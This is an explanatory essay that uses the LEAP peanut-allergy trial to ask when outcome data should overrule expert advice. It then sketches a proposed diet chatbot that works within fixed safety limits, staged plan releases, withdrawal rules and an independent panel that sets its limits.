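For about a decade, experts gave parents advice that probably caused peanut allergies. As peanut allergy became more common, the UK Department of Health advised in 1998 that infants from families with allergies avoid peanuts until age three, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*. US pediatricians issued similar guidance in 2000. This seemed sensible because a child who never eats peanuts can't react to eating them. But studies repeatedly failed to show that avoidance prevented allergies, and health authorities withdrew the advice in 2008 without knowing whether giving infants peanuts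 early would be better.

A comparison between countries suggested that eating peanuts early might help prevent peanut allergy. The allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among children of similar ancestry in Israel, where babies usually start eating peanut snacks at about seven months. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison was a reason to run a trial but not to change the advice to avoid peanuts in infancy.

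*Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) describes the LEAP trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 640 British infants between 4 and 11 months old to eat peanuts regularly or avoid them until the age of five. All the infants were at high risk of peanut allergy because they had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. Before assignment, each infant had a skin-prick test, which measures how much the skin swells when pricked with peanut extract. The researchers excluded another 76 infants who had large swellings and were probably already allergic.

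Infants in the peanut group ate their first portion under observation. Seven reacted. The researchers told their parents not to feed them peanuts but still counted these infants in the peanut group's results. The others ate at least 6 g of peanut protein a week, over three or more meals. At age five, nearly every child ate peanut protein under medical supervision to test for an allergy.

| Skin test at the start | Children assessed | Allergic at five, avoided peanuts | Allergic at five, ate peanuts |
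|---|---|---|---|
| No swelling | 530 | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Small swelling | 98 | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| Both groups | 628 | 17.2% | 3.2% |

*Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* reports that eating peanuts prevented one allergy for every seven infants. Parents knew which group their child was in, which could have biased their accounts, but the feeding tests didn't rely on those accounts. Only ten of the 640 children dropped out. The researchers measured peanut in dust from many of the children's beds, and the typical level was about 22 times as high in the peanut group. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* reports that the benefit lasted when the children stopped eating peanuts for a year.

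An app that judged advice by the problems children had before the final results would have wrongly favored avoiding peanuts. No child died, and serious problems were about equally common in both groups. But the peanut group had more health complaints overall (4,527 compared with 4,287), including more hives and stomach upsets. Nine families also stopped giving peanuts, mostly because their child began to have allergic symptoms. Unlike a crash diet, which looks good early but may do harm later, early peanut feeding causes some problems at first and prevents allergies later.

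The same pattern appeared after guidelines changed in 2017 to recommend early peanuts. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025) reports that the share of young US children diagnosed with peanut allergy fell from 0.79% before the new guidance to 0.45% after it. *Rising trends in infant ER encounters for food-induced allergic reactions* (Chin, Doroudchi and colleagues, 2025) found that visits for food reactions at one Los Angeles hospital rose from 21 to 109 per 10,000 infant emergency visits between 2013 and 2024. Reactions severe enough to need repeated epinephrine or a hospital stay didn't clearly increase. Both results are what we would expect from LEAP, but neither study had a randomized comparison, and Chin and colleagues didn't know which infants had eaten peanuts early.

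LEAP doesn't settle the question for every baby. *Randomized Trial of Introduction of Allergenic Foods in Breast-Fed Infants*, by Perkin, Logan and colleagues, tested early feeding of six foods, including peanuts, in 1,303 infants from the general population. It didn't show a benefit when the researchers compared all the infants by the group they were assigned to. The infants LEAP excluded because of large skin reactions could be in danger from eating peanuts at home.

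### When should data overrule experts?

LEAP suggests four requirements for letting outcome data replace an expert recommendation:

- **Random assignment.** The difference between Britain and Israel pointed the right way, but only a randomized comparison could rule out the other explanations.
- **Clinical outcomes.** The researchers tested whether five-year-olds could eat peanuts safely. They also measured antibodies, but they didn't base their main result on them.
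- **Harm tracking for everyone.** They recorded problems in both groups and followed more than 98% of the children to the end, so few harms could go missing.
- **Supervised exceptions.** Infants had their first portion under observation, which made it reasonable to test something that many experts had considered dangerous.

The last requirement matters most for systems with fixed limits. If an app in 2005 had enforced a rule against peanuts before the age of three, its data could never have shown that the rule was wrong, because nobody who followed it would have given a child peanuts earlier. A rule therefore needs to allow supervised exceptions, through a trial or a clinic. *Parental Understanding and Implementation of Early Peanut Introduction* summarizes current US guidance, which has a similar safeguard in calling for a medical evaluation for infants with severe eczema or an egg allergy.

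The four requirements are deliberately demanding because they apply to overturning advice that protects people. But some expert advice has less support than other advice. The peanut advice had little evidence behind it, so it would have been fair to give that prior a large variance, so that even a modest trial could change it. The advice against living on 300 kcal a day has a far stronger basis.

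Restricting dangerous advice should require much less evidence than loosening a limit. The 17 unexplained deaths on liquid protein diets came from voluntary reports with no control group, but they were still a good reason to stop recommending the diets. If the diets had turned out not to be the cause, people would have missed only one of several ways to lose weight. This reasoning is weaker for a treatment that is hard to replace, such as an effective cancer drug.

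### One diet request through the combined system

A system that uses all of these tools could handle the request from the man with the wedding as follows. The design is an unproven proposal. Researchers have tested several of its parts separately, many of them only in simulations.

The chatbot starts with questions about his height, age, medicines, illnesses and any history of eating disorders. He is 1.80 m tall, takes no medication and has no relevant illness. Three plans are available, and the dietitians who wrote the starting policy would recommend them to people like him with these frequencies:

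- A moderate plan, 500 kcal a day below his needs: 90%
- A stricter plan, 1,000 kcal a day below his needs, with weekly check-ins: 9%
- A liquid diet of 600 kcal a day: 1%

The chatbot applies the fixed rules first. The liquid diet is below 800 kcal, so the chatbot must not recommend it without medical supervision, whatever its score. It can tell him that supervised programs exist and that he would need to ask a doctor whether one is suitable.

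Outcome data then help to choose between the other two. Uncorrected user reports put the stricter plan 3 points ahead. After the operator corrects for bias and includes trial results, the lead shrinks to 1 point. The starting odds for the stricter plan are 9 to 90, or 0.1. With β = 1, the 1-point lead multiplies these odds by e, which gives about 0.27, so the chatbot suggests the stricter plan first to about 21% of people like him. With the uncorrected reports, the share would have been 67%.

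Choosing by chance also lets the operator later compare people who were equally likely to get either plan, if the chatbot records each user's probabilities and users have agreed to take part. This makes ordinary use close to a randomized trial, but only if the operator also follows up the people who ignored the suggestion or quit.

Suppose the man gets the moderate plan. The chatbot tells him roughly how much weight he can expect to lose and how much he is likely to regain. He can ask for the stricter plan instead, because it also passed the rules. The operator contacts him after two weeks, six weeks, six months and two years, each time asking the same questions about weight, dizziness, tiredness and abdominal pain. If he reports a worrying symptom, the chatbot tells him to see a doctor and stops encouraging him to continue the plan. His thumbs-up doesn't affect the chatbot's reward.

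### Releasing and withdrawing a new plan

A new diet plan would go through stages before the chatbot could suggest it to him. The earlier rule for rare harms also works in reverse. If none of *n* users is seriously harmed, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

| Stage | People on the plan | Highest risk consistent with no serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians review the written plan | 0 | Unknown |
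| Supervised pilot | 100 | 3% |
| Randomized trial | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Gradual release | 10,000 | 0.03% |

These figures assume that the operator hears about every serious harm and waits long enough for it to appear. Most of the gallstone cases in the Swedish program came after the weight-loss phase, so a three-month pilot would be too short. Even 10,000 users would be too few to rule out a risk as small as that of dying on a liquid protein diet, so the operator would have to keep tracking harm for as long as it recommended the plan.

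The company running the app should also decide in advance what would make it stop recommending a plan. It could pause new recommendations after a death or serious illness that independent clinicians can't explain, and withdraw the plan if more cases like it appear. This would work better than withdrawing a plan after any death, which would eventually remove every plan in a large app because some users will die of unrelated causes. For known harms, the company could set a numerical threshold, such as twice as many gallbladder removals as on the comparison plan.

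Withdrawing a diet is harder than restoring an older version of a chatbot, because people would still be following the old advice. Coming off a severe diet can also be dangerous, as it was for some people on liquid protein. The operator would have to contact everyone on the plan and tell them how to stop safely, so it needs to record who received which advice.

### Who sets the limits?

The company that runs the app shouldn't set the safety limits alone, because it earns more when users are pleased and keep coming back. A panel that includes doctors, dietitians, eating-disorder specialists and former patients could set the limits, and the company could be required to get the panel's approval before loosening them. Regulators can set minimum rules for every company, as they already do by requiring warnings on very-low-calorie protein products.

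Expert panels have their own biases. They could be too cautious, because a doctor may get more blame for a patient who dies on a strict diet than for one who develops diabetes because nobody offered an effective treatment. A panel should publish its reasons, state how strong the evidence is and set a date for reviewing each limit. The peanut advice lasted a decade, and a scheduled review might have led to a trial sooner.

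The limits should be narrow enough to leave most choices to users. A fixed rule makes sense when a harm is severe, hard to reverse and difficult for the user to notice in time, as with a disturbed heart rhythm. Hunger, slow progress and likely weight regain don't justify a fixed rule, because people can weigh those for themselves. Gallstones are a harder case, but an adult who knows the risk may reasonably accept it, preferably with a doctor involved.

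The man with the wedding can still decide to live on 400 kcal a day, since the rule only stops the chatbot from planning it for him. He might find another chatbot that will. So the chatbot helps him more if, when it refuses, it explains the danger, offers the strictest plan the rules allow and tells him how to find a supervised program.
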